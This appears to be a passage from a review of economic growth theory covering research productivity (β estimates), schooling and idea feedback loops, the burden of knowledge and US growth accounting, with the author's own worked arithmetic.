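With β = 0.2, growth accelerates for well over a century before it settles down, and for the first few decades it is hard to tell apart from growth in Romer's model. With β = 3, the same increase in research can't sustain the economy's initial 1% growth.

### Rising quality and steady growth

The formula offers a simple explanation of why better researchers did not make growth explode. When the quality or number of researchers rises by a constant percentage each year, ideas also grow by a constant percentage. A faster rise in quality makes growth faster but still steady. Growth keeps accelerating only if the percentage growth rate of quality or of the number of researchers itself keeps rising.

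A single jump in quality has only a level effect. Suppose researchers in the example above suddenly became twice as good. Growth of ideas would jump from 0.63% to 1.27% a year, lose half the gain within about 21 years, and eventually return to 0.63%. The stock of ideas would end up 26% larger than it would otherwise have been (own arithmetic). The faster growth can last long enough to look permanent. Jones calculates that an economy growing at 2% a year takes 14 years to get halfway back to a long-run rate of 1% if β is 3, and about 200 years if β is 0.2.

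Growth in researcher quality could speed up if new ideas made researchers better and better researchers found ideas faster. With β = 3 and λ = 1, this loop would be explosive only if each 1% rise in the stock of ideas raised researcher quality by more than about 3%. With β = 0.2, a rise of more than 0.2% would be enough (own arithmetic).

Jones doubts that human quality can rise steadily forever, let alone accelerate. It could keep rising if learning were linear in skill, as Lucas assumed, but Jones finds essentially no evidence for that. If each year of education instead makes a researcher 5% more productive, researchers with twenty years of education are about 2.7 times as productive as people with no schooling (own arithmetic), and the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive. Jones adds that under Lucas's assumption, countries that invest more in education should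 grow faster permanently. The United States, with its high level of schooling, should therefore have outgrown other countries throughout the twentieth century, but it did not.

That leaves the number of researchers, which cannot grow faster than the population forever. The semi-endogenous model therefore also has a linear equation, in which population grows in proportion to its size. Jones argues that this case is different because reproduction really is proportional, since a larger population has more potential parents. This is a better justification than Lucas had for skill, but it does not guarantee that population growth will stay positive, and fertility has fallen in much of the world. If the number of researchers stopped growing in the example above, all growth would have to come from quality, and ideas would grow by 0.3% a year (own arithmetic).

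Policy is also less powerful in Jones's 1995 model, where subsidies to research or investment speed up growth only temporarily. He counted this in the model's favour because nothing in the previous century of American experience seemed to have changed the growth rate permanently.

### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

Romer had left whether research opportunities diminish as an empirical question. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tried to answer it by comparing research effort with progress in the whole American economy and in particular industries, products and firms.

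Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is the computer chip. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law), a roughly constant growth rate of about 35% a year. But they find that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. If β were zero, this increase in research should have made chip density grow 18 times as fast.

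When growth is steady, the formula above implies that β equals λ times the growth rate of effective research, divided by the growth rate of ideas. An 18-fold increase in research over some forty years is about 7% a year, and dividing that by idea growth of 35% a year gives a β of 0.2 (own arithmetic), which matches the figure Jones reports for Moore's law. For the American economy as a whole, he reports a β of about 3, meaning research effort grew roughly three times as fast as productivity. For corn and soybeans, β is 6 or 7. These estimates all assume that λ is 1.

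When β is above 1, as with a β of 3, a given research team's absolute gains shrink each year, as well as its percentage gains. With the β of 0.2 for chips, the team's percentage gain shrinks, but it still adds more transistors per chip each year than it did the year before. β is low for chips despite a huge increase in research effort because chip density grew five times as fast as that effort.

The data determine only the ratio λ/β, which is about 1/3 for the whole economy and 5 for chips (own arithmetic). If λ were 0.75 instead of 1, the estimate of β for the whole economy would fall from 3 to 2.25, but the formula would give the same long-run growth rate. The estimates treat the whole decline in research productivity as permanent. If part of it is temporary, the true β is lower.

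### Did the estimates allow for better researchers?

They did so only in part. According to the OECD's discussion of the study, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of scientists, rather than counting researchers, and call the result the effective number of researchers. For the whole economy, they use the wages of highly educated workers in general.

If a laboratory spends $10 million in a year when the typical graduate earns $100,000, it counts as having 100 effective researchers, whether it employs 100 typical graduates or 50 exceptional ones at $200,000 each. The method therefore adjusts for differences in skill at a given time, as far as pay reflects them. It also adjusts for any weaker researchers hired as research expands, since they earn less and so count for less.

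But if every graduate is twice as skilled some decades later, and earns twice as much for that reason, the laboratory needs $20 million to employ 100 typical graduates. Dividing by the new wage of $200,000 still gives 100 effective researchers, although by the definition of skill used here they are worth 200 of the earlier ones. A general rise in the quality of graduates does not change the measure, because it raises spending and the wage by the same proportion.

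If quality did rise in this way, effective research grew faster than the estimates show, and β is higher. Suppose productivity grew by 1.3% a year. A β of 3 then implies that research grew by 3.9% a year, and adding 0.9% a year for unmeasured quality would raise β to about 3.7 (own arithmetic). Leaving quality out has little effect on a forecast that assumes quality will keep rising at the old pace. It matters more if quality starts to rise much faster, because the same speed-up produces less growth when β is higher.

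### The product-line reply

Other economists accepted Jones's evidence but not his change to Romer's model. In 1998 and 1999, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt published models that keep β at zero but apply it to each product line separately. In these models, the share of resources a society puts into research again permanently affects growth, so economists call them fully endogenous. They are also called Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter.

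Suppose an economy has 100 researchers working on ten products, and each product improves by 2% a year. The economy then expands to 1,000 researchers and 100 products. There are still ten researchers per product, so each product still improves by 2% a year. Total research has risen tenfold without any change in growth, even though ideas have not become harder to find.

The treatment of quality is less clear. If the number of products grows in proportion to the number of researchers but not to their skill, effective research per product rises as researchers get better. With quality growing by 0.9% a year, the growth rate would double about every 77 years (own arithmetic). If the number of products also grows in proportion to skill, better researchers have no effect on growth. The historical record fits the second case better, unless quality has hardly risen.

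The number of researchers raises a similar problem. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers who were scientists and engineers engaged in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, from about 0.25% to more than 0.75%. If the number of product lines had grown as fast as the workforce, there would have been three times as many researchers per line, and growth should have tripled. Defenders can reply that product lines multiplied faster than workers, but the lines would have had to multiply at just the right speed to offset the rise in research.

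The 2020 study was partly meant to test this theory within a single product line or firm, where its prediction is sharpest. If β were zero there, more research on the same product would bring proportionally faster improvement. Bloom and colleagues found no such proportional gain in chips, crops, the treatment of cancer and heart disease, or individual firms. This is direct evidence against a β of zero, though product lines are hard to define. If computer chips count as many lines rather than one, some of the 18-fold rise in chip research may have gone into greater variety.

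Statistical tests on whole economies have been more favorable to the theory. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed the studies that compare the two and found much support for the Schumpeterian side, but criticized their methods. Because nobody counts product lines, these tests need a proxy for their number, such as the size of the workforce. Any proxy that happens to grow at about the same rate as research will make the theory fit well. The product-level studies avoid this problem and are the stronger evidence that β is above zero, at least for the products they cover.

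## Models that join schooling and research, 1966 to the 2010s

Lucas explained how skill grows while holding ideas constant. Romer and Charles Jones took skill as given and explained how ideas grow. Whether better researchers and better ideas can speed each other up depends on how skill affects research and how ideas affect learning. Economists began to connect skill with new technology in 1966, but each of the main models leaves out one of these two effects.

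### Education and the adoption of ideas

Skill can raise productivity without producing new ideas, by helping people put existing ones to use. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, distinguished routine jobs, such as running a power saw, from jobs in which people must keep up with change. They drew their evidence from American farming, where better-educated farmers adopted productive innovations earlier, apparently because they got more out of farm journals and government bulletins. Less educated farmers sensibly waited to see how their neighbours fared. Nelson and Phelps conceded that part of this correlation could be spurious, since prosperous, progressive families might both educate their children and try new methods.

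In their simpler model, education shortens the delay between a technique's invention and its use. If the best available technology improves by 2% a year, cutting the delay from 20 years to 10 makes the economy about 22% more productive, and growth then continues at 2% (own arithmetic).

Their second model lets the speed of adoption depend on how much there is to adopt. If A is the best technology that exists and P is the technology in actual use, then

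dP/dt = c(h) · (A − P)

where c(h) rises with education. Suppose A grows at a constant rate g. Practice then ends up growing at g too, and the gap (A − P)/P settles at g/c(h). With g at 2% and c at 4%, the gap is 50%, so practice is at two-thirds of the frontier. If more schooling doubles c to 8%, practice at first grows by 4% a year, gets halfway to its new path in about seven years, and ends up at 80% of the frontier, again growing by 2% (own arithmetic).

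Education therefore has only a level effect in both models. Neither has an equation for how people acquire skill, skill doesn't enter research, and the frontier advances at a rate set outside the model. There is a weak link from ideas back to skill, because the return to education is higher when technology improves faster and falls to zero in the long run if technology stands still. Faster research could lead people to stay in school longer, but the number of years they can spend there is limited.

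Charles Jones gave learning an equation in *Human Capital, Ideas, and Economic Growth*, written in the 1990s. Skill there is the range of existing ideas that a person has learned to use:

dh/dt = m · h^ζ · A^(1−ζ)

where m rises with years of schooling and ζ is below 1. Dividing by h gives a growth rate of m·(A/h)^(1−ζ), which is high when a person is far behind the frontier and falls as they catch up. In the long run skill grows exactly as fast as ideas, and schooling determines how close to the frontier people get. For a country that takes its ideas from the rest of the world, long-run growth is again the rate g at which others push the frontier forward.

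This equation does not have to be linear in skill alone, because people have more to learn as ideas accumulate. It also preserves Romer's distinction between skill and ideas. But it describes people who use ideas, and the consequences are different if the same people also discover them.

### Linear schooling in place of population growth

In Jones's research equation, lasting growth needs ever more effective research. If the number of researchers can't rise forever, skill has to. Lutz Arnold published a model that combined schooling and research in 1998, and Funke and Strulik (2000), in *On Endogenous Growth with Physical Capital, Human Capital and Product Variety*, followed with one that also includes physical capital. As Chilarescu and Viasu, in *Some Considerations on the Model of Endogenous Growth with Physical Capital*, restate the Funke–Strulik model, population is constant and people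 divide their skill between production, research and further study. The two equations that matter here are

dh/dt = B · h · (study share)

dA/dt = δ · h · (research share)

The first is Lucas's learning equation with ζ = 1. The second is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 1, so research output is proportional to skill and the existing stock of ideas does not affect it.

When the number of people is constant, ideas grow in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of skill, according to the formula in the previous section. Here λ/β is 1, so ideas and skill end up growing at the same rate, which is B times the study share.

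Funke and Strulik set B at 5% a year, the value Lucas had inferred. With their parameter values, people spend about 17% of their time studying, skill and ideas both grow by 0.9% a year, and income grows by 1.8% (own arithmetic from the equations as Chilarescu and Viasu give them). The learning equation determines these rates, and the productivity of research, δ, has no effect on them. Doubling δ would eventually make the stock of ideas twice as large as it would otherwise have been, and growth would then return to its previous rate.

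Chilarescu and Viasu object that the model doesn't properly determine how much people study, because at the going wage each household is equally well off whether it studies a little more or a little less. The objection matters more for the path towards balanced growth than for the balanced path itself, because once all growth rates are constant, only one share of time spent studying keeps the return to study equal to the interest rate.

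In Funke and Strulik's model, a developing economy first accumulates physical capital, then skills, and finally new products. Chilarescu and Viasu report that Maurizio Iacopetta showed in 2010 that innovation can also come before education in the same model, which fits the historical record better, since formal schooling spread well after industrialisation began. If research started before mass schooling, education can't have started it, though it may have sustained it.

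### Better-educated children in place of more of them

These models show that skill can replace population growth, but not why families would choose to exchange one for the other. *The Past and Future of Knowledge-based Growth* (Strulik, Prettner and Prskawetz, 2012) proposed an explanation. In the G-7 countries, population growth and productivity growth rose together until about 1920. Population growth then fell while productivity growth kept rising until the 1970s, and average schooling rose from 0.6 years in 1860 to 11.9 in 2000. Across 67 countries between 1940 and 2000, a one percentage point decrease in labour force growth was associated with an increase of roughly one point in productivity growth. Strulik and colleagues note that causation could run from productivity to population, and the estimate for the G-7 alone is too imprecise to be useful.

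Parents in the model care about how many children they have and how well educated those children are. While incomes are low, they have many children and pay for no schooling. Once income passes a threshold, they have fewer children and educate them. Each child takes up almost 9% of an adult's time in the calibrated model, so parents who have one fewer child can earn more and add part of the extra income to their total spending on education. Skill per person therefore rises by more than the number of people falls, and effective research grows even in a shrinking population.

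The skill of the next generation is

h(next) = E · (e/w) + basic skill

where e is spending on each child's education, w is the wage for one unit of skill, and E is the productivity of schooling. A parent with skill h earns w·h for full-time work, and rich parents spend a constant fraction of that on each child. So e/w is proportional to h, and each generation's skill is a fixed multiple of the last generation's. This is ζ = 1 again, applied to inheritance between generations rather than to study within a life.

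In Strulik and colleagues' model, skill raises research output more than headcount does. They argue that two people may have the same idea but one person won't have the same idea twice, so they discount only headcount for duplication. With their parameter values, doubling everyone's skill doubles research output, while doubling the population adds only 15% (own arithmetic). In Jones's version the two have the same effect. The argument is reasonable, though two brilliant researchers can still make the same discovery. Strulik and colleagues also chose the strength of duplication to fit the late twentieth century, so the good fit isn't independent evidence for it.

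In the long run of their calibration, skill grows by 0.3% a year and the population shrinks by about 0.4%. With β at 0.7, ideas then grow by about 0.3% a year (own arithmetic). Before that, growth is faster for a long period because schooling expanded so much in the twentieth century. The model overstates productivity growth by about a factor of two and starts mass education about two generations too late, but it closely matches schooling between 1960 and 2000.

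Strulik and colleagues find it easier to imagine skill being passed on in fixed proportion forever than population growing forever, because people take up space, unlike the value of knowledge. Charles Jones points out that, with a fixed proportion, a child whose parents have twice as much human capital as another child's would have to learn twice as much in each hour at school, and he doubts that children do.

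### Dividing by the teacher's wage

The model's steady growth depends on the division by w in the schooling equation. Without it, a given sum of money would always buy the same amount of skill. New ideas raise wages, and higher wages would then pay for more education per child. Better-educated children would find more ideas, which would raise wages again. Strulik and colleagues say in a footnote that human capital would then grow "hyper-exponentially", with a growth rate that keeps rising.

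Dividing by the wage prevents this because teachers' pay rises along with everyone else's, so the extra money buys no more teaching. This is realistic for an education that consists of teachers' time. It also means that better ideas do not make an hour of teaching more effective, whether through better textbooks, better methods or better things to teach. Strulik and colleagues say that they need the assumption for stability.

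### The condition for a joint explosion

To see how strong that link would have to be, let both effects operate at once, with a constant number of people who divide their time in constant proportions:

dh/dt = b · h^ζ · A^χ

dA/dt = c · h^λ · A^(1−β)

The new exponent, χ, measures how much ideas help learning. If χ is 0.1, a 1% larger stock of ideas makes people learn 0.1% faster. The constants b and c contain everything that doesn't change. The derivation that follows is this report's own.

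Take ζ below 1 and β above 0. If the stock of ideas rose by 1% and stayed there, skill would eventually rise by χ/(1−ζ) per cent, at which point diminishing returns to learning would have used up the benefit. If skill rose by 1% and stayed there, ideas would eventually rise by λ/β per cent. Going once round the loop therefore turns an extra 1% of ideas into χ/(1−ζ) × λ/β per cent. If that product is above 1, every round adds more than the one before. The condition for this is

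λχ > (1−ζ)β

The growth rates confirm it and show that the result is a finite-time blow-up. Dividing each equation by its own variable gives the growth rate of skill, g_h = b·A^χ/h^(1−ζ), and the growth rate of ideas, g_A = c·h^λ/A^β. These growth rates themselves change at the following percentage rates:

g_h changes at χ·g_A − (1−ζ)·g_h

g_A changes at λ·g_h − β·g_A

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the ratio g_h/g_A falls when it is above (χ+β)/(λ+1−ζ) and rises when it is below, so it settles there. Putting that ratio into the second line leaves a simple rule: g_A changes at the rate k·g_A, where

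k = (λχ − (1−ζ)β) / (λ + 1 − ζ)

This is the power law from the opening section with p = 1 + k. If k is positive, which requires λχ to exceed (1−ζ)β, ideas and skill both become infinite 1/(k·g_A) years after the ratio settles.

When skill tracks the frontier, as in Charles Jones's learning equation, χ equals 1−ζ and the condition reduces to λ > β, or a returns ratio above 1. The table shows this case with ζ = 0.5, χ = 0.5 and λ = 1, for ideas that initially grow at 1% a year (own arithmetic).

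| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of ideas after 100 years | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Growth of ideas after 200 years | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Ideas become infinite after | 375 years | 600 years | never | never |

If ζ is 1, learning has no diminishing returns and the right-hand side of the condition is zero. Any positive χ then produces a blow-up, however quickly ideas get harder to find, though a higher β delays it. If skill initially grows by 0.9% a year, χ is 0.1 and λ is 1, the blow-up comes after about 330 years with β = 0.2 and about 3,400 years with β = 3 (own arithmetic).

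The equations don't account for people learning in generations. If each round of improvement takes 30 years, skill can't become infinite at a finite date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by then. Growth per generation still rises without limit, however, so the model by Strulik and colleagues, which moves in steps of one generation, would produce ever-faster growth rather than infinite skill if it left out the teacher's wage.

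### What each model leaves out

The table places the four models in this system.

| Model | Effect of skill (ζ) and ideas (χ) on learning | Skill in research | Long-run growth of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Phelps | skill is given | no | set from outside |
| Charles Jones's skill model | ζ below 1, χ = 1−ζ | no, if ideas come from abroad | set from outside |
| Funke and Strulik | ζ = 1, χ = 0 | yes, with λ = 1 and β = 1 | same as skill |
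| Strulik and colleagues | ζ = 1, χ = 0 | yes, with λ = 1 for skill and β = 0.7 | about 0.3% a year |

In all the models where skill drives research, ideas have no effect on learning. Lasting growth with a constant or shrinking population requires ζ to be exactly 1 in these models, and with ζ = 1 even a small positive χ makes growth explode. Linear learning therefore requires two exact values, ζ = 1 and χ = 0. A model with ζ below 1 can let ideas help learning and still have steady growth, but only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

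In that last case the feedback isn't wasted. If the number of researchers grows at n per year and the loop is too weak to explode, ideas grow in the long run at

λ·n / (β − λχ/(1−ζ))

The feedback loop between ideas and researchers' skill has the same effect as a lower β. With λ = 1, β = 3 and the number of researchers growing by 1% a year, ideas grow by 0.33% a year without the loop and by 0.5% if skill tracks the frontier (own arithmetic). In this example, the loop raises the growth rate by half but does not make it accelerate.

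The estimates of β in the previous section do not account for any general rise in the quality of graduates, so they measure only the part of the growing difficulty that better researchers have not offset. If ideas caused that rise in quality, the measured β is already net of the human feedback loop and estimates the whole of β − λχ/(1−ζ). The measured value of 3 for the American economy is then direct evidence that the loop is far from explosive. This inference would be less secure if skill were still catching up with earlier ideas, because the loop would then be stronger than the past century suggests.

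In the previous section's example, unmeasured growth in quality puts the full β at about 3.7, so growth would explode only if each extra 1% of ideas raised skill by more than 3.7%. Skill rose by just 0.7% for each 1% of ideas, and part of that rise came from more years at school rather than from ideas (own arithmetic).

### The burden of knowledge

All of this assumes that χ is zero or positive, but new ideas also give students more to learn. Benjamin Jones (2008), who is not the Charles Jones of the earlier sections, starts *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* from the fact that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation of researchers must either train for longer, which leaves less time for research, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had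 the original idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

To test this, Jones used 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. He looked up inventors' dates of birth on a public website and found them for about 56,000 inventors. These inventors aren't a random sample, but the other trends look the same among them.

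| Measure | Change over time | How general |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first invention | up 0.66 years per decade | up in 29 of 36 fields |
| Inventors per patent | from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period | up in all 36 fields |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | down 6% per decade | down in 34 of 36 fields |

Because the records start in 1975, an inventor's first patent in the data may not be their first ever. Jones therefore measured age only for people who first appeared after 1985 and were then aged 25 to 35. To measure specialisation, he used only lone inventors, since a team member can move to a new field by relying on a colleague who knows it.

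He also compared fields. He measured how much knowledge lies behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Fields with larger citation trees have larger teams, and their lone inventors change field less often. Drug patents have 2.9 inventors on average, compared with 1.4 for amusement devices.

Inventors' age at first patent doesn't follow the pattern. In 31 of the 36 fields, from furniture to nuclear technology, the average is about 29, whereas a simple version of the theory predicts that people in deeper fields start later. Jones explains this by the way people choose their field. If one field demanded much more training for the same income, fewer people would enter it, so in equilibrium every field offers a similar reward and its entrants get a similar amount of education. Researchers in deeper fields specialise more instead of training longer. In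 his model, the training a person needs depends on the breadth of their field multiplied by the depth of knowledge in it, so when depth doubles, someone who trains for the same time can cover half the breadth. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that universities award degrees at similar ages in every subject.

Longer training alone adds little to the burden. If the age of first invention had risen by 0.66 years per decade for a century, a career that now lasts from 29 to 65 would be about 15% shorter than at the start. That is a loss of less than 0.2% a year, which is small compared with the 18-fold rise in the research needed to double chip density. Larger teams may have reduced output per inventor more. If each inventor has worked on as many patents as before, the growth in team size means that total patents divided by the number of inventors fell by about a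 quarter in 24 years (own arithmetic). Patents may have become more valuable, which would offset some of the loss.

Jones shows that the burden slows growth just as a shrinking supply of good ideas does. The burden is one possible reason β is positive, and existing estimates of β already include its effect, so subtracting it from researcher quality would count it twice. But the burden does weaken the case for a strong link from ideas to skill. In Charles Jones's learning equation, people keep pace with the frontier on a constant amount of schooling, but inventors have needed somewhat more schooling and have kept pace with only a shrinking part of the frontier.

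Later studies of outstanding researchers have similar findings. Benjamin Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that people who make notable inventions have been starting their careers later, and that they don't make up for it by being more productive beyond early middle age. The shift is closely related to the age at which they finish a doctorate. Researchers therefore have fewer productive years, and the loss is worse if raw ability peaks in youth. Jones, Reedy and Weinberg (2014), in *Age and scientific genius*, reviewed the wider literature and likewise report that the average age of great scientific contributions has risen substantially since the early twentieth century. They also stress that some scientists make pioneering contributions far earlier or later than others.

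## How much growth came from more schooling: the accounts from Denison to the 2020s

Average schooling in the United States rose for most of the twentieth century, and since the early 1960s economists have tried to estimate how much this added to growth. They use growth accounting, which divides a country's past growth among immediate sources such as more equipment, a more skilled workforce and better ideas. In the main accounts, schooling contributed a fifth to a third of American growth. These accounts are much less informative about researchers, because economists assumed rather than measured how much schooling improved researchers.

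### Skill measured by pay

The accounts use wages as a measure of skill. Suppose people who left after high school earn $20 an hour and college graduates earn $30. An hour of a graduate's work then counts as an hour and a half of a school-leaver's. The accounts hold these wages fixed because pay also rises when technology improves. If the graduates' share of all hours worked rises from 20% to 40% over twenty years, average pay at the fixed wages rises from $22 to $24. The accounts record this as a 9% gain in skill, or about 0.4% a year (own arithmetic).

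Many accounts use a simpler rule, that each extra year of school raises workers' skill by a fixed percentage, usually 5% to 7%. The rule is based on work by labour economists following Jacob Mincer, who studied schooling and earnings in the 1970s. They have found that each extra year goes with roughly the same percentage rise in pay. At 7%, a rise in average schooling from 8 to 14 years over 80 years makes workers 52% more skilled, or about 0.5% a year (own arithmetic).

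Without the inheritance between generations that Lucas assumed, skill grows under this rule only if each generation stays in school longer than the last. To keep skill growing at 0.5% a year, average schooling must rise by a year every 13 to 14 years. At that pace, the average would reach 20 years of schooling in 80 years, and in about 600 years people would be in school from age six until they retired at 65 (own arithmetic).

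The accounts also differ in how they convert skill into output. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, so a 0.5% rise in skill directly raises output by about 0.33%. But higher skill also makes it worthwhile for firms to buy more equipment, and once they have bought it, output is up by the full 0.5%. Denison credited the effect of the extra equipment to capital, whereas Charles Jones credits it to skill. The same rise in schooling therefore contributes about 50% more to growth in Jones's accounts than in Denison's (own arithmetic).

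### Estimates since 1962

In the 1950s, economists found that growth in capital and hours worked explained surprisingly little of the rise in output per hour. *Search for the Sources of Growth* reports that even in Denison's figures for 1929 to 1982, 83% of the rise was unexplained before any adjustment for education. Denison found ways to break down the unexplained part by estimating the effects of education and other changes in the workforce, and the gain from workers leaving low-productivity farms.

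In his 1962 book on the sources of American growth, Denison credited education with 0.67 percentage points of the 2.93% annual growth in total output between 1929 and 1957, or 23% of it. He attributed only three-fifths of the pay gaps between schooling groups to schooling itself, leaving the rest to ability and family background, which lowered his estimate. But he counted days of attendance as well as years, which raised it because American children had come to attend many more days a year. If labour receives three-quarters of income, his estimate corresponds to skill growth of about 0.9% a year (own arithmetic), the same figure that Lucas used. Denison (1962), in *Education, Economic Growth, and Gaps in Information*, called the study "rather speculative".

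Charles Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) was the first paper to break American growth into its sources using the semi-endogenous model, in which lasting growth needs ever more research. Output per hour grew by 2.0% a year between 1950 and 1993, while the average adult's schooling rose by about four years. If each year of school adds 7% to output per hour, the extra schooling contributed 0.63 percentage points a year, or 32% of growth. Jones credits another 49% to the rising share of workers who do research and 16% to growth in the workforce, which supplies more researchers even when their share is constant. The working paper of the same title (Jones 2000) gives rounder figures of 30%, 50% and 10 to 15%. The published article's conclusion says schooling accounts for "more than one-third" of growth, but its tables give 32%.

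In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), Fernald and Jones extended the account to 2007 and found a smaller contribution from schooling. In his 2021 survey, Jones made a rough calculation for income per person that also allows for more women entering paid work and for less discrimination in who gets which job. The table compares the estimates, in percentage points of growth a year.

| Account | Period | Growth to explain | Schooling or skill | Larger share of workers in research | More workers |
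|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denison (1962) | 1929–1957 | total output, 2.93 | 0.67 (23%) | no estimate | no estimate |
| Jones (2002) | 1950–1993 | output per hour, 2.0 | 0.63 (32%) | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Fernald and Jones (2014) | 1950–2007 | output per hour, 2.0 | 0.4 (20%) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Jones (2021) | since the 1950s | income per person, 2.0 | 0.5 (25%) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The estimated share of growth due to schooling fell from 32% in 2002 to 20% in 2014, mainly because Fernald and Jones measured skill differently. Attainment had risen by about a year per decade, and they note that a 6% return to each year of schooling would still add 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. But they used a labour quality index by Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Jon Samuels, which grows more slowly. As Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels (2018) explain in *Educational Attainment and the Revival of US Economic Growth*, such an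 index weights workers by the average pay for their age, sex and education. Young people and women earned less than average, so their entry into the workforce in large numbers between 1947 and 1973 counted as a loss of skill and offset part of the gain from education. After 1973, those young workers raised the index as they gained experience.

Including experience is sensible because people learn at work. The adjustment for sex is more doubtful, because the pay gap between men and women partly reflects discrimination, which the index counts as lower skill. The index also depends on who has a job. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, employers hired many less educated workers, which slowed the growth of measured quality. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, those workers were the most likely to lose their jobs, so the average schooling of those still employed rose without anyone having learned more.

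Jorgenson and colleagues also report that nearly 80% of American growth between 1947 and 2014 came from more capital and labour, including better-educated labour, and only 20% from higher productivity. This seems to contradict Jones, who credits about two-thirds of growth to ideas. The estimates differ partly because Jorgenson and colleagues explain total output, which grows whenever the population does, and count all growth in equipment as a separate source. They also treat research as a form of investment and credit it with the return on that investment, which is small.

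Jones instead credits research with all the growth that capital and schooling don't explain. If anything else raised productivity, his figure for research is too high. He found that even if a quarter of growth came from sources outside the model, schooling and the rising share of researchers would still account for at least 60%. Schooling's contribution would not change, because he calculates it only from years of school and wages.

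### What the accounts assume about researchers

The 32% that Jones credits to schooling is the effect of more skilled people producing goods. His model can also account for better-educated researchers, by weighting each one by their skill raised to an exponent. With an exponent of 1, a researcher with twice the skill counts as two. But Jones sets the exponent to zero in the calculation, so every scientist and engineer counts the same, whether they worked in 1950 or 1993. Effective research is therefore a head count for the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain, and it grows by 4.8% a year.

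He reasons that nobody gets hired as a researcher without a certain level of education, so a rise in the national average need not make researchers any better. Much of the rise happened below that level. In 1940 fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school, and by 1993 more than 80% had. The assumption is reasonable for years of schooling, but it leaves out any improvement in what researchers learned during those years.

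To estimate how much the assumption matters, suppose researchers' skill had grown as fast as everyone else's, by 0.63% a year, and the exponent were 1. Effective research would then have grown by about 5.5% a year instead of 4.8%. Since ideas grew at the same rate either way, each 1% of growth in research must have produced less growth in ideas, and the returns ratio λ/β would fall from 0.27 to 0.24. Better researchers would account for 0.15 percentage points of growth a year, and the increase in the number of researchers would account for that much less. Schooling's total share would rise from 32% to 39% (own arithmetic).

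The accounts of 2014 and 2021 also count researchers without adjusting for changes in their quality. All of these accounts measure the skill of the workforce as a whole, which rose by around half a per cent a year, so none of them is evidence that researchers improved yet growth stayed steady.

### Steady growth from a run of level effects

In Jones's model, more schooling and a larger share of workers in research both have only level effects. Growth should therefore have been higher while these changes were happening and lower before and after. Instead, growth has been roughly steady for well over a century.

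Jones answers by distinguishing balanced growth, in which constant growth rates can continue forever, from what he calls a constant growth path, in which they last only for a time. A single one-year rise in schooling speeds up growth briefly, while a rise of one year every eleven years keeps growth about 0.6 percentage points higher for as long as it continues (own arithmetic). Someone looking only at income could not tell such a regular series of one-off gains from permanent growth.

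Jones estimates that such temporary gains supplied about 80% of US growth between 1950 and 1993. Only the part due to the growing workforce, about 0.3 percentage points a year, could have continued once schooling and the share of researchers stopped rising. If official statistics understate growth and output per hour really grew by 3% a year, the temporary share would still be 78%.

In the model, schooling's contribution to growth disappears as soon as average schooling stops rising, while research's contribution fades more slowly. With λ/β at 0.2 and the workforce growing by 1% a year, Jones calculates that the growth rate of ideas would halve about 13 years after these gains end if λ is 1, and after about 26 years if λ is 0.5. After fifty years with λ at 1, productivity would be 32% below its old trend.

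Jones's account explains why rising schooling didn't make growth explode. Years of schooling rose in roughly a straight line, each year added a similar percentage to skill, and added schooling didn't make the next year of schooling come sooner or count for more. The account doesn't explain why schooling and research rose so evenly, because Jones takes both trends from the data and leaves their causes to later work.

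The explanation also depends on more coincidences of timing the further back it is applied. School enrolment began to rise sharply only around 1900, when growth was already close to its later rate. Jones cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that much of nineteenth-century growth came from a rising rate of investment in physical capital. That rate could not rise forever, and when it stopped rising, schooling and research took over as sources of growth. One temporary source may have replaced another at about the right time, and a new one could replace schooling in the same way. But each additional replacement the explanation requires is more reason to look for a force that kept growth steady.

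### Rising schooling as a source of balance

Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2017) propose such a force in *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa*, but they start from a different puzzle. Between 1947 and 2013, the quality-adjusted price of equipment fell by 3.8% a year relative to the price of consumption, and the price of all investment goods fell by 2.0%, so a given amount of saving bought more and more capital. Uzawa proved in 1961, in a theorem separate from his later model of schooling, that growth can't be balanced in these conditions unless firms can substitute capital for labour with an elasticity of exactly 1. At that elasticity, when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use 1% more of it relative to labour, so its share of income doesn't change.

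A survey that Grossman and colleagues cite puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.4 to 0.6. At that level, ever-cheaper capital should have reduced capital's share of income, yet the share was very stable from 1945 until about 2000. They argue that schooling rose just enough to prevent the decline. In their model, cheaper and more plentiful capital raises the productivity of educated workers by a larger percentage than that of uneducated ones, so staying in school pays better and people stay longer. The more educated workforce then needs more capital to work with, which absorbs the extra supply and keeps capital's share constant.

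In the simplest version of their model, each person divides life between school and work. The share spent at work shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and that percentage is proportional to the rate at which capital improves. Income per person grows at the rate at which technology improves labour, plus α/(1−α) times the rate at which it improves capital, where α is capital's share of income. If α is one-third and capital improves by 2% a year, the second term adds 1 percentage point to annual growth, which is half of actual American growth (own arithmetic).

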